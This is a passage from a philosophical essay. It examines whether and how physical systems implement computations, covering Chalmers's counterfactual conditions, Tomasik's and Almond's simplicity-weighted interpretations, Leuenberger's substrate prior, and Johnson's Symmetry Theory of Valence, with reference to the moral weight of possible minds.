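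The philosopher Curtis Brown objects instead, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, that these machines are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. This matters to anyone who thinks, as Tomasik does, that a robot with a giant lookup table isn't conscious because it skips the intermediate steps. Requiring separate parts doesn't by itself guarantee intermediate steps, so a supporter of Chalmers would have to specify those steps when describing which machines have minds.

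### Computers as mechanisms

Chalmers asks which objects match a given formal machine, while the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini starts with the objects and asks what kind of mechanism a computer is. A mechanism, in his sense, is a set of parts organised to do something, as the chambers and valves of a heart are organised to pump blood. According to Piccinini in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a computing mechanism is organised to manipulate "vehicles" by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of those vehicles. In an electronic gate, for example, the vehicles are voltages. The gate responds to whether they are high or low, and it would work the same way if the wires were a different colour. A rock isn't organised to manipulate anything in this way, so it doesn't compute.

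On this account, a mechanism can compute even if its states don't represent anything. That is an advantage for a theory of consciousness, because the alternative seems to make a person's experience depend on what someone takes her brain states to mean. But the account has to define a mechanism's function. Percy asks whether brains have the function of thinking, viruses the function of replicating, and rivers the function of flowing downhill, and doubts that we can decide which of these count as functions without an observer. A reader, Eric Thomson, asked whether simple enzymes might also count as computers under Piccinini's definition.

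In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robust mapping account. If several physical states all count as the computational state A, each must give exactly as much information as A does about what the computation has done and will do. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature shows whether the machine is in the first 0 or the second, which can't be determined from the state 0 alone. The rock with the clock and dial seems to fail for the same reason, since the clock shows which occurrence of A this is.

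Other philosophers disagree with all of these accounts. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, says that many of his colleagues have settled on the mechanistic account, but he argues that laptops and nervous systems compute, unlike stomachs and hurricanes, because their states have meanings. David Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, thinks that computing is a way people use objects. On his view, an astronomer who waits to see when the planets line up is using the solar system as a computer, though nothing about the planets has changed. Gamez finds no theory of implementation convincing, including Chalmers's. His example shows that whether we call something a computer can depend on how we use it. But Chalmers's conditions are about causal organisation, and the example doesn't show that the planets had no definite causal organisation before the astronomer looked.

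The variety of accounts is a bigger problem for the claim that implementation removes arbitrariness. Chalmers, Piccinini and Shagrir agree about rocks for different reasons, and those reasons could lead to different verdicts about an enzyme or an unusual computer. Each account might be objective once we had chosen it. But philosophers often judge these accounts by how well they fit computer science and psychology. If two accounts fit those sciences equally well but disagreed about whether some system could suffer, we would still have to choose between them.

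### Does deleting idle code change what a program feels?

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that the counterfactual condition makes experience depend on things that never happen. The version of this objection on Reducing Suffering uses a computer program. Suppose a complicated program, R, is conscious when it runs on a particular input. For example, R might control a robot whose camera is pointed at a red square. R contains many instructions of the form "if the camera shows red, do this; otherwise, do that".

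We know what the input will be, so we can replace every variable that stores information from the camera with the value it will have. Call the resulting program R′. Some branches of R′ can never run, such as the instructions for a blue square. We delete them and call the result R″. When the robot looks at the red square, R″ carries out roughly the same operations as R, except that it no longer checks which branch to take. But R″ would carry out those operations whatever was in front of the camera, so it violates the counterfactual condition. If that condition is necessary for consciousness, R is conscious and R″ is not, or is less so, although we deleted only instructions that would never have run.

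Bishop makes the deletions one at a time, and throughout, the robot keeps reporting that it sees a red square. If R has a vivid experience of red and the final version has none, then deleting unused code must at some point weaken or end the experience, which he finds implausible. He deliberately modeled the argument on Chalmers's own thought experiment about replacing neurons with silicon chips, where it also seems incredible that one small replacement could make a patient's experience disappear.

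Chalmers replied that the two cases differ because the patient with silicon chips still responds to the world as she did before, whereas the robot now goes through a fixed sequence of steps whatever is in front of it. Bishop answered with another robot, which still runs all of R but whose camera connection is broken, so its memory always contains a picture of a red square. This robot doesn't respond to what is in front of it either, but its program and data are the same as before, so its experience should be the same too.

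I don't think this answer works as a reply to Chalmers's condition.

 

The broken robot is no longer sensitive to the outside world, but it is still sensitive to its internal state. If its memory had contained a blue square, R would have run different instructions. R″ has neither kind of sensitivity. Chalmers had already made a similar point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Her brain would still respond if something stimulated her optic nerve or visual cortex, so she meets the condition if we count those stimulations as inputs.

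That leaves Bishop's original puzzle of how code that never runs could affect what someone feels. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989. Chalmers mentions it in a note and says it needs separate discussion.

The best reply is probably to accept that R″ may feel whatever R feels, but deny that it follows that a rock does too. To show that if a robot has experiences, every open physical system has them, Bishop has to move from R to R″ and then from R″ to a rock under Putnam's interpretation. Deleting unused branches only gets him from R to R″. When R″ adds two stored numbers, the numbers cause the processor to store their sum, and a different pair would have caused it to store that pair's sum instead. Nothing similar is true of the stages Putnam picks out in a rock.

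This reply requires a weaker condition than Chalmers's, and the dispositional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Klein (2008), offers one. On this account, an object makes a computational transition only if it manifests a disposition to do so, as a glass manifests its fragility when it breaks. The warming rock has no disposition to go from one temperature to the next, since the sun causes the warming. A supporter of this account could say that experience depends on the dispositions a system manifests, and that R and R″ manifest nearly the same ones.

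But the reply makes the condition less precise. It isn't always clear which parts of a system are idle. If a neuron never fires during an experience but would have silenced another neuron by firing, its staying quiet is part of why the other one fired. We can also keep simplifying R″. Since its inputs never vary, we could replace "add 2 and 3" with "5", and do the same for every other operation, until the program only prints a list of answers worked out in advance. Hardly anyone who thinks R is conscious would say the same of the list. The reply doesn't settle where between R″ and the list the experience disappears, and Tomasik avoids the question by treating sensitivity to other inputs as one factor in a graded weight.

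### Percy's three kinds of arbitrariness

Percy accepts that causal conditions greatly weaken Searle's wall objection. But he argues that anyone who says which algorithm an object runs still has to make three choices, and that physics doesn't favour any option. He is arguing against the claim that algorithms explain conscious experience. An explanation of experience can't rely on an observer to make these choices, because observers already have experiences, and because it would be strange if one person's interpretation could determine whether another person was conscious.

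**Meaning assignment** is the choice of what the states stand for. A machine's output of 1, 0, 0 could mean a hundred apples, four permutations or a quarter. In Gamez's example, the same change in a computer's memory turns "red" into "sun" if we read it in 8-bit letters, and "ruin" into "raid" if we read it in 6-bit letters. Percy thinks this is a serious problem for theories on which a conscious state has to represent something. It isn't a problem for theories that depend only on causal structure. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 everywhere in a machine doesn't change how its parts affect one another, so it doesn't change what these theories imply about the machine.

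**Mechanism designation** is the choice of which inputs and outputs to pay attention to. Percy illustrates it with a small circuit:

| The two inputs | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 0 and the other is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who looks only at Output A sees a machine that detects whether the inputs differ, while someone who looks only at Output B sees an AND gate. Someone who looks at both sees a machine that adds two binary digits. A grandfather clock is ambiguous in the same way. Its hour marks divide half a day into 12 equal parts, but the moments when its hands overlap divide the same period into 11.

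It isn't obvious that anyone has to choose among the computations an object implements. Chalmers agrees that most objects implement several automata, and he treats each of these as a separate fact about the object. On his view, the circuit detects differences, computes AND and adds, all at the same time. Percy considers this answer and worries that it will make minds too common, though he doesn't think it has to. He imagines a billion grains of sand on a flat plane. They can form an enormous number of patterns but very few mechanisms, because a grain that has fallen can't do anything else. A complicated enough algorithm might be just as rare in nature, but Percy complains that nobody has specified one. He finds that very simple systems could satisfy minimal versions of many of the signs of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew from leading scientific theories in 2023. For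 instance, part of a system "broadcasts" information if it sends its state to two other parts that do different things with it.

**Environment delineation** is the choice of where a system ends. Suppose a blind woman types a maths question into a laptop, and a robot reads it from the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. To her, the laptop and robot together are one machine that answers questions, but we could also count them as two. Physics doesn't seem to determine which count is right, because everything interacts with its surroundings, at least through gravity, which nobody knows how to block.

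This third choice causes the most trouble. Suppose we again accept every option, so that every way of drawing the boundary defines a real system. A woman watching a river is then part of a larger system that includes the river, and that system also runs whatever algorithm makes her conscious, since it contains her brain. So does the system that includes her, the river and a nearby tree. If running the algorithm is enough for consciousness, there are a great many conscious systems where we thought there was one.

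Percy considers three ways to avoid this. We could say that only the smallest system that runs the algorithm is conscious, but brains contain redundant parts, and we would have to explain why adding some parts leaves a mind conscious while adding others doesn't. We could look for a physical boundary, such as the shape of an electromagnetic field, but then a computer that ran the right algorithm without the right field wouldn't be conscious. We could adopt integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much a system's parts form a unified whole. Under this theory, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems is conscious. Percy objects that having the highest score doesn't cause anything beyond what the mechanisms already cause, and that the theory allows even protons to be dimly conscious.

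Percy concludes that computational theories face a trilemma. They are attractive because they seem to offer causal relevance (consciousness helps to explain what we do), substrate neutrality (any material will do) and assignment discrimination (most things aren't conscious). He thinks that every theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these. He would give up assignment discrimination and accept that minds are nearly everywhere. He adds that this might not matter much to ethics, because we would owe little to minds that we can't interact with or whose good we can't know. That may be true of a pond, but it's less convincing for the woman and the river, since a system that feels what she feels presumably suffers when she does, and we know how to make her suffer.

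Percy's argument therefore seems to be mainly about counting. Every system that includes the woman might clearly meet Chalmers's conditions, but the conditions don't determine whether these systems contain one mind or thousands. This is a large gap in the claim that facts about implementation come first and leave little for ethics to decide.

Percy circulated *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* as a draft for feedback in February 2024. In October 2025, its PhilArchive entry listed no other version and no citations, so the argument has probably not been reviewed by a journal or received a published reply. The general worry has had some influence outside journals. The forum essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* describes algorithmic arbitrariness as the most pressing problem for computational functionalism, and its author reports that their confidence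 in the view fell from about 80% to about 30%.

### What the conditions settle and what they leave open

If something close to Chalmers's conditions is correct, they settle these questions:

- The popcorn, the rock and the wall don't run a human mind, however cleverly someone interprets them.
- A recording of a brain's activity doesn't run the computation that the brain ran.
- The park bench does run its two-state machine. Almost everything computes something, and only complicated computations are rare.
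- An electronic gate computes both AND and OR, and nobody has to decide which one it really computes.

They leave these open:

- How independent the parts of a system have to be, and whether a value that moves around in a computer's memory belongs to a part at all.
- Whether parts that do nothing during an experience contribute to it.
- Where a system ends, and how many minds there are when several overlapping systems all meet the conditions. Each half of Bostrom's divided wire brain may meet them, and so may the two halves together.
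- Which computations involve any experience, whether the experience is good or bad, and how much it matters. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story.

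## The view that every interpretation counts, weighted by its simplicity

Under Chalmers's conditions, an interpretation of a rock or a brain either counts or it doesn't. Tomasik suggests on Reducing Suffering that every interpretation should count, but contrived ones very little. On this view, the bag of popcorn runs the tortured brain, though to such a tiny degree that we can usually ignore it. This avoids having to find the exact point at which an object stops running a mind, but it requires measuring how contrived each interpretation is, and most of the view's problems come from that measurement.

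### Tomasik's formula

Call a physical system p and an interpretation of it i. The computation that p runs under i is c(p,i). Each computation c has a moral value V(c), and each interpretation has a weight w(p,i,c). Tomasik's formula is:

value of p = Σᵢ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

The symbol Σᵢ means that we calculate the product for every interpretation and add the results. The weights for each system sum to 1, so its value is a weighted average. For example, if half the weight goes to an interpretation on which the system feels a pain worth −10, and half to one on which it feels a pleasure worth 4, its value is −3.

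Tomasik thinks we could set the weights by intuition, but he also suggests making them proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the interpretation's description length in binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit then halves the weight. Suppose a system has only two interpretations, a natural one on which it has a mildly pleasant experience and a contrived one on which it undergoes terrible torture:

| Interpretation | K | 2⁻ᴷ | Value | Value × 2⁻ᴷ |
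|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 30 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Contrived | 130 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | −1,000,000,000 | −7.3 × 10⁻³¹ |

The torture is a billion times as bad as the pleasant experience is good, but it contributes about 10²¹ times less. Once we scale the weights to sum to 1, the system's value falls short of 1 by less than one part in 10²¹.

Real systems have a vast number of contrived interpretations, so we can't ignore them all just because each has a tiny weight. But the popcorn can be interpreted as a sleepy cat as easily as a tortured brain, and we have no obvious reason to expect the bad interpretations to outweigh the good ones.

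One reason to give simpler interpretations more weight is that a contrived interpretation, like the one for the popcorn, has to contain nearly all of the computation itself. Tomasik adds that a natural interpretation helps us predict things. If we know that the thirst signals in a dog's brain are firing, we can predict that the dog will look for its water bowl. But if someone claims that the molecules in a wall are running the same dog's brain, with its thirst signals firing, we learn nothing about where the molecules will go next.

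This is a good reason to prefer natural interpretations, but it doesn't determine how quickly the weight should fall. If the weight halved only once every ten bits, the contrived interpretation in the table would have 1/1,024 of the natural one's weight, and the torture would outweigh the pleasant experience by nearly a million to one. A mathematical objection to such a slow decline is that the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so the weights might add up to infinity, and we couldn't scale them to sum to 1. Halving the weight with every bit keeps the total finite as long as no complete program in the language is the beginning of another, but a faster decline would also keep it finite.

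Besides favoring simpler interpretations, Tomasik would give more weight to those whose transitions are reliable and would still hold on other inputs. His example is a program that makes Santa Claus visit New York if the wind is blowing in London, and otherwise makes the Earth orbit the sun. On a calm day in London, the world seems to run this program correctly. The interpretation still deserves little weight, because Santa wouldn't have come if the wind had blown. If we set the weight of every such interpretation to zero, we get the counterfactual condition back, so we can treat Chalmers's view as a special case of Tomasik's formula.

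Simplicity can also help us decide whether an experience is good or bad. Suppose a learning program takes an action three times and receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111. It takes the action three more times, receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and then avoids the action. Many computers use a code in which numbers that begin with 1 are negative. In that code, the rewards are 3, 6, 7, −1, −5 and −8, and the program's behaviour makes sense. If we read them as ordinary binary numbers, the last three are 15, 11 and 8, and the program stopped taking the action just after receiving its largest rewards. We could explain that too, but the interpretation would be longer.

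### Almond's measure

Paul Almond, an independent writer on AI and philosophy, developed a similar idea in a series of articles called *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*. His website is offline, but Reducing Suffering links to archived copies. Almond calls a program that finds a computation in a physical system an "algorithm detector". A mind's measure is the proportion of all possible detectors that find it. This proportion is higher for a mind that a short detector can find than for one that only very long detectors can find. This gives us a reason to halve the weight for each additional bit of detector length, because about one in 2³⁰ long random bit strings begins with any particular 30-bit program.

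steven0461 (2009), in *Taking Occam Seriously*, recommended these articles to other readers of LessWrong, and Almond replied to their objections in the comments. He asked them to imagine a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself, so that finding it takes a longer and longer program. When does the mind cease to exist? A commenter called SilasBarta suggested drawing the line where the detector becomes longer than the program it is looking for. By then the detector is doing all the work, like the owner of a computer who has to check every answer by hand. Almond answered that he would want his money back for a computer that left him almost all the work, too. If the mind is a program of 10²¹ bits, he didn't see why a detector of 10²¹ bits should find a conscious being while a detector one bit longer finds nothing.

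SilasBarta also noted that an ordinary computer's interpretation stays the same however long the computer runs, whereas the wall's has to keep growing. Almond replied that we might care about only ten seconds of the computation, which a fixed interpretation can cover. I think the formula fits both points well. The wall's interpretation takes longer to describe with every step, so its weight falls quickly as the computation goes on, and a moment of pain under such a contrived interpretation gets much more weight than an hour of it.

 

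Almond mainly wanted to know what a person should expect to happen. Suppose there are two simulations of you. One is about to see a red ball and the other a blue one, and you don't know which you are. If someone makes the second simulation slightly harder to find, Almond thinks you should become slightly more confident of seeing red. He doesn't think this would change the second simulation's experience. For him, low measure means something like fewer observers, which makes it natural to multiply a mind's value by its measure. But someone could accept his advice about the balls without accepting that the second simulation's pain matters less.

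Another commenter, loqi, asked what happens if the encrypted mind gives its key to a few friends. The mind is then easy for them to find and hard for everyone else. Under Tomasik's definition, the answer depends, strangely, on whether the key is part of the physical system, because the interpreting program receives a full description of that system and can use any key in it. If someone leaves the key on a slip of paper beside the computer, the mind has a much greater weight in the system that includes the paper than in the computer alone. Percy's question about where a system ends therefore still matters, even though nobody has to decide which interpretation is correct.

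### Why simple computations may dominate

A penalty for complexity also reduces the weight of the interpretation on which a brain runs a mind. Suppose this interpretation takes 60 bits to specify and the mind's experience is worth 1. Suppose the brain also runs a trivial computation that takes only 5 bits to specify and is worth a trillionth as much. The trivial computation gets 2⁵⁵ (about 3.6 × 10¹⁶) times the weight, so it contributes about 36,000 times as much to the brain's value as the mind does.

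Almost everything runs trivial computations, as the park bench does, and the counterfactual condition doesn't exclude them. Less abstract definitions have the same problem. Reducing Suffering defines reinforcement as continuing to do something and doing it to a greater degree. A falling ball meets this definition because it keeps falling and falls faster.

Tomasik admits that his weights strongly favour such computations. One response he considers is that we might value them so little that they don't dominate. In the example, the trivial computation would have to be worth less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) argues that every physical process has some kind of consciousness, but that our concern can still fall very steeply as systems get simpler. However, to solve the problem in general, value has to fall faster than the weight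 rises. Such a steep decline is arbitrary if the only reason for choosing it is that it makes humans matter more than benches.

Tomasik's other response is to accept the result, which would support his view that suffering in fundamental physics, perhaps even in electrons, might outweigh all the suffering of humans and other animals.

We can ignore many trivial computations when making decisions, because they go on whatever we do. A patient's brain passes from "before noon" to "after noon" whether or not a doctor relieves her pain, so we can ignore that computation when deciding whether to treat her. But we can't ignore trivial computations that our actions do affect. Heating a house changes the motion of an enormous number of air molecules. If the simple computations in those molecules have any value, someone who follows the formula may have to give them more weight than the family inside.

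We also need a rule for which systems to count before we can add up the values that the formula gives them. Tomasik defines a physical system as any subset of the universe, and each system's weights sum to 1, whether it is a brain or a pebble. If we treat the two halves of a pebble as separate systems, their weights total 2. We could also count the whole pebble and the parts from every other way of dividing it.

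### Why the Bayesian version finds physics

Tomasik also considers a version that doesn't simply favour the shortest interpretation. It uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. We pretend that some computation, together with an interpretation, generated the physical system at random, and then ask how likely each pair is to have done so:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) × P(c,i)

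We use the left-hand side as the weight. P(c,i) is the probability of the pair before we look at the system, and it is higher for simple pairs. P(p | c,i) is the probability that the pair would produce exactly this system, and it is higher for detailed pairs. A computation that has only a 0 where the computer has a voltage of 0.31 leaves the exact voltage to chance, which lowers this probability. We might hope that something in between, such as a mind, would best combine simplicity and detail.

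Made-up numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a brain as a mind, and that this description leaves 100 bits of physical detail to chance every second. The laws of physics and the brain's exact starting state take 5,000 bits to describe, but leave nothing to chance. After t seconds, the mental description scores 2 to the power −(1,000 + 100t), while the physical one still scores 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The scores are equal after 40 seconds, and after a minute the physical description scores higher by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰.

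As Tomasik notes, scientists judge theories in much the same way, by how simple they are and how well they predict the data. With enough data, this method should lead to the true laws of physics. Those laws are a reasonable answer to what the brain is computing, but they don't help a functionalist, because a rock obeys the same laws. We would have to look for the moral difference between a rock and a brain in the details of their physics.

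We could require the interpretation to predict only some of the facts, such as which neurons fire. A description of the brain as a mind might then rank highest, but only because we had decided that the other physical details didn't matter. If we required it to predict only movements of the arms and legs, a different description might rank highest.

### The choice of language

The invariance theorem limits how much description lengths can depend on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant C such that, for every x:

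|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C

C need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters that let each language run programs written in the other.

For many purposes, this makes the choice of language unimportant. A difference of 20 bits is negligible when estimating the complexity of a million-bit file. But the ratio between two interpretations' weights depends on the difference between their description lengths, so adding 20 bits to one description changes the ratio by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, however long the descriptions are. If the other description also becomes 20 bits shorter, the ratio changes by a factor of about a trillion.

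The choice of language for describing interpretations can change whether a system's experience counts as good or bad. Suppose a system feels pain worth −1 under a 50-bit interpretation and pleasure worth 1 under a 60-bit interpretation. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the system's value is about −0.998. In another language, the first interpretation might take 70 bits while the second still takes 60. The system's value is then about 0.998, although nothing about the system has changed.

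A constant of 20 bits is also optimistic, because an interpreter for a real programming language usually takes thousands of bits. And for any interpretation, however contrived, someone could invent a language that expresses it in a single symbol.

The same weighting appears in a theory, now called UDASSA, about what observers should expect to experience. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combined a "universal distribution" over patterns of information with the assumption that you should think of your present experience as a random draw from it. *Summary of UDASSA* defines the measure of a string of bits as the probability that a given universal machine will output it when running a random program. Different machines give different probabilities. LessWrong's *UDASSA* explains that the theory is universal in a limited sense, because any rival's probabilities can exceed UDASSA's by at most a factor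 that depends only on how complicated the rival is. If it takes 20 bits to specify the rival, that factor is about a million. This bound is useful for avoiding wildly wrong predictions, but it is less reassuring if we want to know how much someone's pain matters.

To choose among languages, Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, recommends using a reference computer that is itself as simple as possible, but measuring the computer's simplicity already requires a language. In the comments on steven0461's post, Almond tried to avoid this circularity by describing a way to test which of two languages is less biased towards particular uses. The test compares them directly, without using a third language or any facts about hardware or physics. Even if it works, someone would still have to explain why the least biased language measures how much a mind matters.

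We could also use many languages and divide our concern among them. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* takes a similar approach to different ways of weighting possible worlds. A person might give one weighting 2% of her concern, and it would keep that share even if she learned that space contained a hundred times as many stars as she had thought. This prevents any one weighting from dominating the others. But she still has to choose the shares, and in the example where pain turns into pleasure, dividing concern equally between the two languages gives the system a value of zero.

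How serious this problem is depends on metaethics. Tomasik thinks that people choose what to count as suffering, so he can treat the programming language as one more choice. Sticking to one language would at least make his verdicts consistent. A realist about suffering can't treat the language as a choice, because the amount of pain someone feels can't depend on which language an ethicist prefers. She might treat the weights as probabilities that each interpretation is correct, but then she would need a reason to think that there is a correct one.

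### Does a mind matter less if it is harder to describe?

Leuenberger imagines that a scientist has scanned a philosopher's brain and simulated it on a supercomputer. The philosopher and the simulation are in identical rooms, each with a red door and a blue door, and neither knows which of them is the original. If the original leaves through the red door, he receives a large sum of money, but if the simulation does, it is tortured to death. If they leave through the blue door, the original gets nothing and the simulation dies painlessly.

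Leuenberger thinks the philosopher should compare the shortest programs that would generate his experience in each case. Such a program has to compute the history of the universe, find the right mind in it, determine what that mind is computing, and derive the experience. In a brain, the movements of electric charge correspond closely to the activity of neurons. For the supercomputer, the program also has to interpret currents as numbers, and those numbers as the positions, shapes and electrical activity of virtual neurons. If this takes only 20 extra bits, the philosopher is about a million times as likely to be the original as the simulation. Leuenberger expects real software to take far more, so the philosopher walks through the red door and collects the money.

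Leuenberger concludes that a realistic digital copy of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain, even though the two function in the same way. Leuenberger compares this with two places, one containing a thousand people and the other ten. If you don't know which place you are in, you are a hundred times as likely to be in the first, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. But it contains more consciousness because it contains more people. The brain and its copy are one person each, so the comparison doesn't show that the copy has less experience.

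The natural objection is that a mind's pain shouldn't matter less just because the mind is harder to describe. If the simulation screams and begs for the torture to stop for exactly the same reasons as the original would, it seems irrelevant that someone would need a longer program to find it. Leuenberger accepts that the practical consequences could be large. If digital minds had a low enough weight, people could make copies of themselves to do unpleasant work without having to worry about exploiting them. An unscrupulous employer could even encrypt the computers to make the workers matter less.

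Defenders of the weighting can reply that it measures how hard a mind is to find in the world, rather than penalising anyone for having a complicated mind, and that this is a natural extension of counting copies. Suppose only one of 1,024 identical computers runs a certain mind. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it takes 10 bits to specify which one, and the mind gets a weight of 1/1,024 from this part of the description. If four of the computers run it, four different 10-bit addresses lead to it and its total weight is 4/1,024, so four copies count four times as much as one. The weighting also works in an infinite universe, where there might be infinitely many copies of everyone and ordinary counting wouldn't help.

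This reply shows that one formula can cover both copies and contrived interpretations, but not that the two are morally alike. If three of the four computers stop running the mind, three fewer minds may be suffering, whereas encrypting all four leaves the number of sufferers unchanged. The formula also measures the proportion of computers running the mind rather than the number. With 2,048 computers and eight copies, the weight is 8/2,048, the same as before, although twice as many minds are in pain.

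The view also has a problem with very simple minds. Leuenberger notes that the shortest program for the experience of an animal with very few neurons might generate it directly, without computing a universe. Most of the experience's weight would then come from a program that doesn't refer to any actual animal, so preventing the pain of a billion such animals would hardly change the total. We could avoid this by requiring the program to use information about a physical system, but that would be a validity condition, and we would have to decide how much information was enough.

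## The view that value should be defined in physical terms

Mike Johnson thinks a theory of moral value should refer only to physics, because physical facts stay the same however anyone interprets them. He avoids the problem of choosing a programming language because he doesn't define pain as a computation. His candidate theory identifies the pleasantness of an experience with a kind of symmetry.

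### Why Johnson wants a frame-invariant definition

In physics, a quantity is frame-invariant if every observer gets the same value for it. Suppose one observer measures two flashes of light as 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. A second observer, who travels from the first flash to the second at three-fifths of the speed of light, measures the flashes as 4 seconds apart and in the same place. The two observers disagree about the time and the distance, but both get the same "interval" between the flashes, because √(5² − 3²) = √(4² − 0²) = 4.

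Johnson uses the term for anything that stays the same whatever interpretation an observer adopts. Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, criticises the Foundational Research Institute, a group in Berlin that studied how to reduce suffering, for relying on something that isn't frame-invariant. Under one interpretation, shaking his bag of popcorn tortures someone, and under another it doesn't. His argument comes to this:

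1. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her.
2. Which computation a system runs does depend on how someone interprets it.
3. So being in pain can't consist in running a computation.

Chalmers rejects the second step because he thinks his conditions make implementation objective. Tomasik accepts it, calling computations "observer-relative" in a passage that Johnson quotes. But he rejects the first step because he thinks that people partly choose what counts as suffering. Johnson thinks this makes Tomasik's position inconsistent and leaves people with no way to settle disagreements about who suffers.

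Taylor suggested excluding the popcorn by asking how it would have behaved if the computation had gone differently. Johnson replied that we would first need a frame-invariant way to translate a change in the computation into a change in the popcorn. Otherwise we could leave the popcorn as it is and choose a new interpretation that fits the changed computation. This is a good objection to any rule that lets us reinterpret the system in each case, but not to Chalmers's rule, which requires a single interpretation to hold in all cases.

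Johnson later softened his position slightly. A reader showed him a paper's calculation that the counterfactual condition excludes all but a tiny fraction of the computations an object might otherwise run. He agreed that this was progress, but doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as messy as a brain. He also suspected that a successful account of computation would turn out to be physics under another name.

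### McCabe on computer memory

For a more formal argument, Johnson relies on Gordon McCabe. In *Universe creation on a computer* (2004), McCabe asks whether our universe could be a program running on a computer in another universe. He concludes that it couldn't, because a digital simulation of a tornado or a person is only an electronic process, not an actual tornado or person.

Each logical state of a computer's memory corresponds to many electronic states, because a 1 can be any voltage within a range. When the same program runs twice, the memory goes through the same 1s and 0s but not exactly the same voltages. The 1s and 0s stand for numbers only by convention, so the learning program's rewards could be negative in one code and positive in another. A simulated tornado consists of numbers that stand for air pressure and wind speed. Under a different convention, the same memory wouldn't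 resemble a tornado even roughly.

McCabe contrasts this with a wind-tunnel model, which represents a racing car by sharing its shape, and with a brain state, which represents something we see because light from it affects the brain. A light switch in the "on" position can represent the number 1, but only because someone decides it does, and someone else could decide it represents the colour black. He thinks digital simulations are like the light switch. He leaves open whether an analog computer could do better, since its physical quantities might vary in the same pattern as the thing it simulates.

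Johnson infers from McCabe's argument that nobody can map computations onto physical processes precisely, but the argument doesn't show this. A gas's temperature is objective even though many arrangements of its molecules give the same temperature. The boundary between 0 and 1 needn't be arbitrary, because a computer's circuits respond in the same way to every voltage within a range.

The point about numbers is a version of Percy's meaning assignment, so it isn't a problem for functionalists who care only about causal structure. McCabe argues that a digital simulation doesn't share the structure of what it simulates because its circuits and voltages don't resemble it. Their physical layout doesn't, but the circuits could still have the causal pattern that Chalmers requires.

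### Faraday and the force of life

Taylor was willing to accept that no simple rule may exist. Johnson replied with his comparison to electromagnetism. He imagined people telling Faraday that electricity and magnetism were God's will and had no pattern to find. Believing them would have delayed the discovery of a unified theory, and Johnson worried that people who accept a messy account of consciousness are making the same mistake.

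Johnson admits that consciousness might instead be like élan vital, the force that supposedly made things alive. Biologists never found a law of élan vital, because life turned out to be a collection of processes that usually occur together. Johnson thinks there is some evidence that consciousness is not like this. When scientists give up a concept like élan vital, they can usually replace it with clearer ones, but people who try to do this with consciousness, including Tomasik, seem to become less certain about what matters. Johnson acknowledges that they take their uncertainty as a sign that moral value is extremely complicated. The uncertainty could be explained either by that or by consciousness being unlike élan vital.

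Johnson says a theory should persuade us the way Faraday's work did, by leading to new predictions that experiments could refute. The comparison gives us good reason to look for a unifying theory but little reason to expect success, since we could equally compare the search to the one for élan vital. It also doesn't tell us what to do in the meantime. We can act without a theory and still hope to find one, as sailors in 1810 could use compasses without a theory of magnetism.

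### The Symmetry Theory of Valence

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Johnson wrote a short book about it in 2016, and a colleague published an extract online the following year. In the extract, Johnson (2017), in *Principia Qualia*, makes three assumptions:

- For every experience, there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure.
- This object has a rich structure, probably including a geometry.
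- Valence is a real and precise feature of experiences, so there should be a concise equation for it.

His hypothesis, the Symmetry Theory of Valence, is that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience.

Johnson argues that if an experience and the mathematical object representing it have the same structure, a simple feature of one should correspond to a simple feature of the other. Pleasantness seems to be a simple feature of a whole experience and very important to us, so he looks for a simple, important property of the whole mathematical object. Symmetry is one such property, but the object's size or number of dimensions might also qualify.

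He chooses between them partly by looking for things that feel better or worse than we would expect from evolution. His main example is music. Even two-month-old babies seem to find harmonious sounds more pleasant, and hearing two of your favourite songs at once is much worse than hearing one. He thinks this suggests that pleasure has something to do with regular patterns.

*PrincipiaQualia*, a summary of the book by the Qualia Research Institute, explains how to measure symmetry by counting the transformations that leave an object unchanged. A square has eight: four reflections and four rotations, including the rotation by zero degrees. An oblong rectangle has four. A four-sided shape with no regularity has only the zero-degree rotation.

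This measure is simple, but it implies that a tiny change in someone's brain might remove most of her pleasure. If we move one corner of a square slightly in a random direction, its number of symmetries falls from eight to one. Johnson recognises that one misplaced point can break a symmetry, and he suggests compressibility as another measure, because a symmetrical object contains repetition and so has a shorter description. But description length depends on the programming language, so this measure has the same problem as Tomasik's weights.

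The size of a symmetry group also can't go below one, which leaves no values to represent pain. QRI associates pleasure with symmetry (a major chord), neutral feelings with asymmetry (white noise) and pain with "antisymmetry" (nails on a chalkboard). The theory therefore needs something besides the size of the symmetry group to distinguish pain from a neutral feeling.

Despite these problems, the theory illustrates what Johnson wants. A single equation would apply to humans, bats, aliens and computers, and nobody would need to ask which computations they were running. But the theory lacks a way to work out the mathematical object for any of them.

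### Tests of the theory

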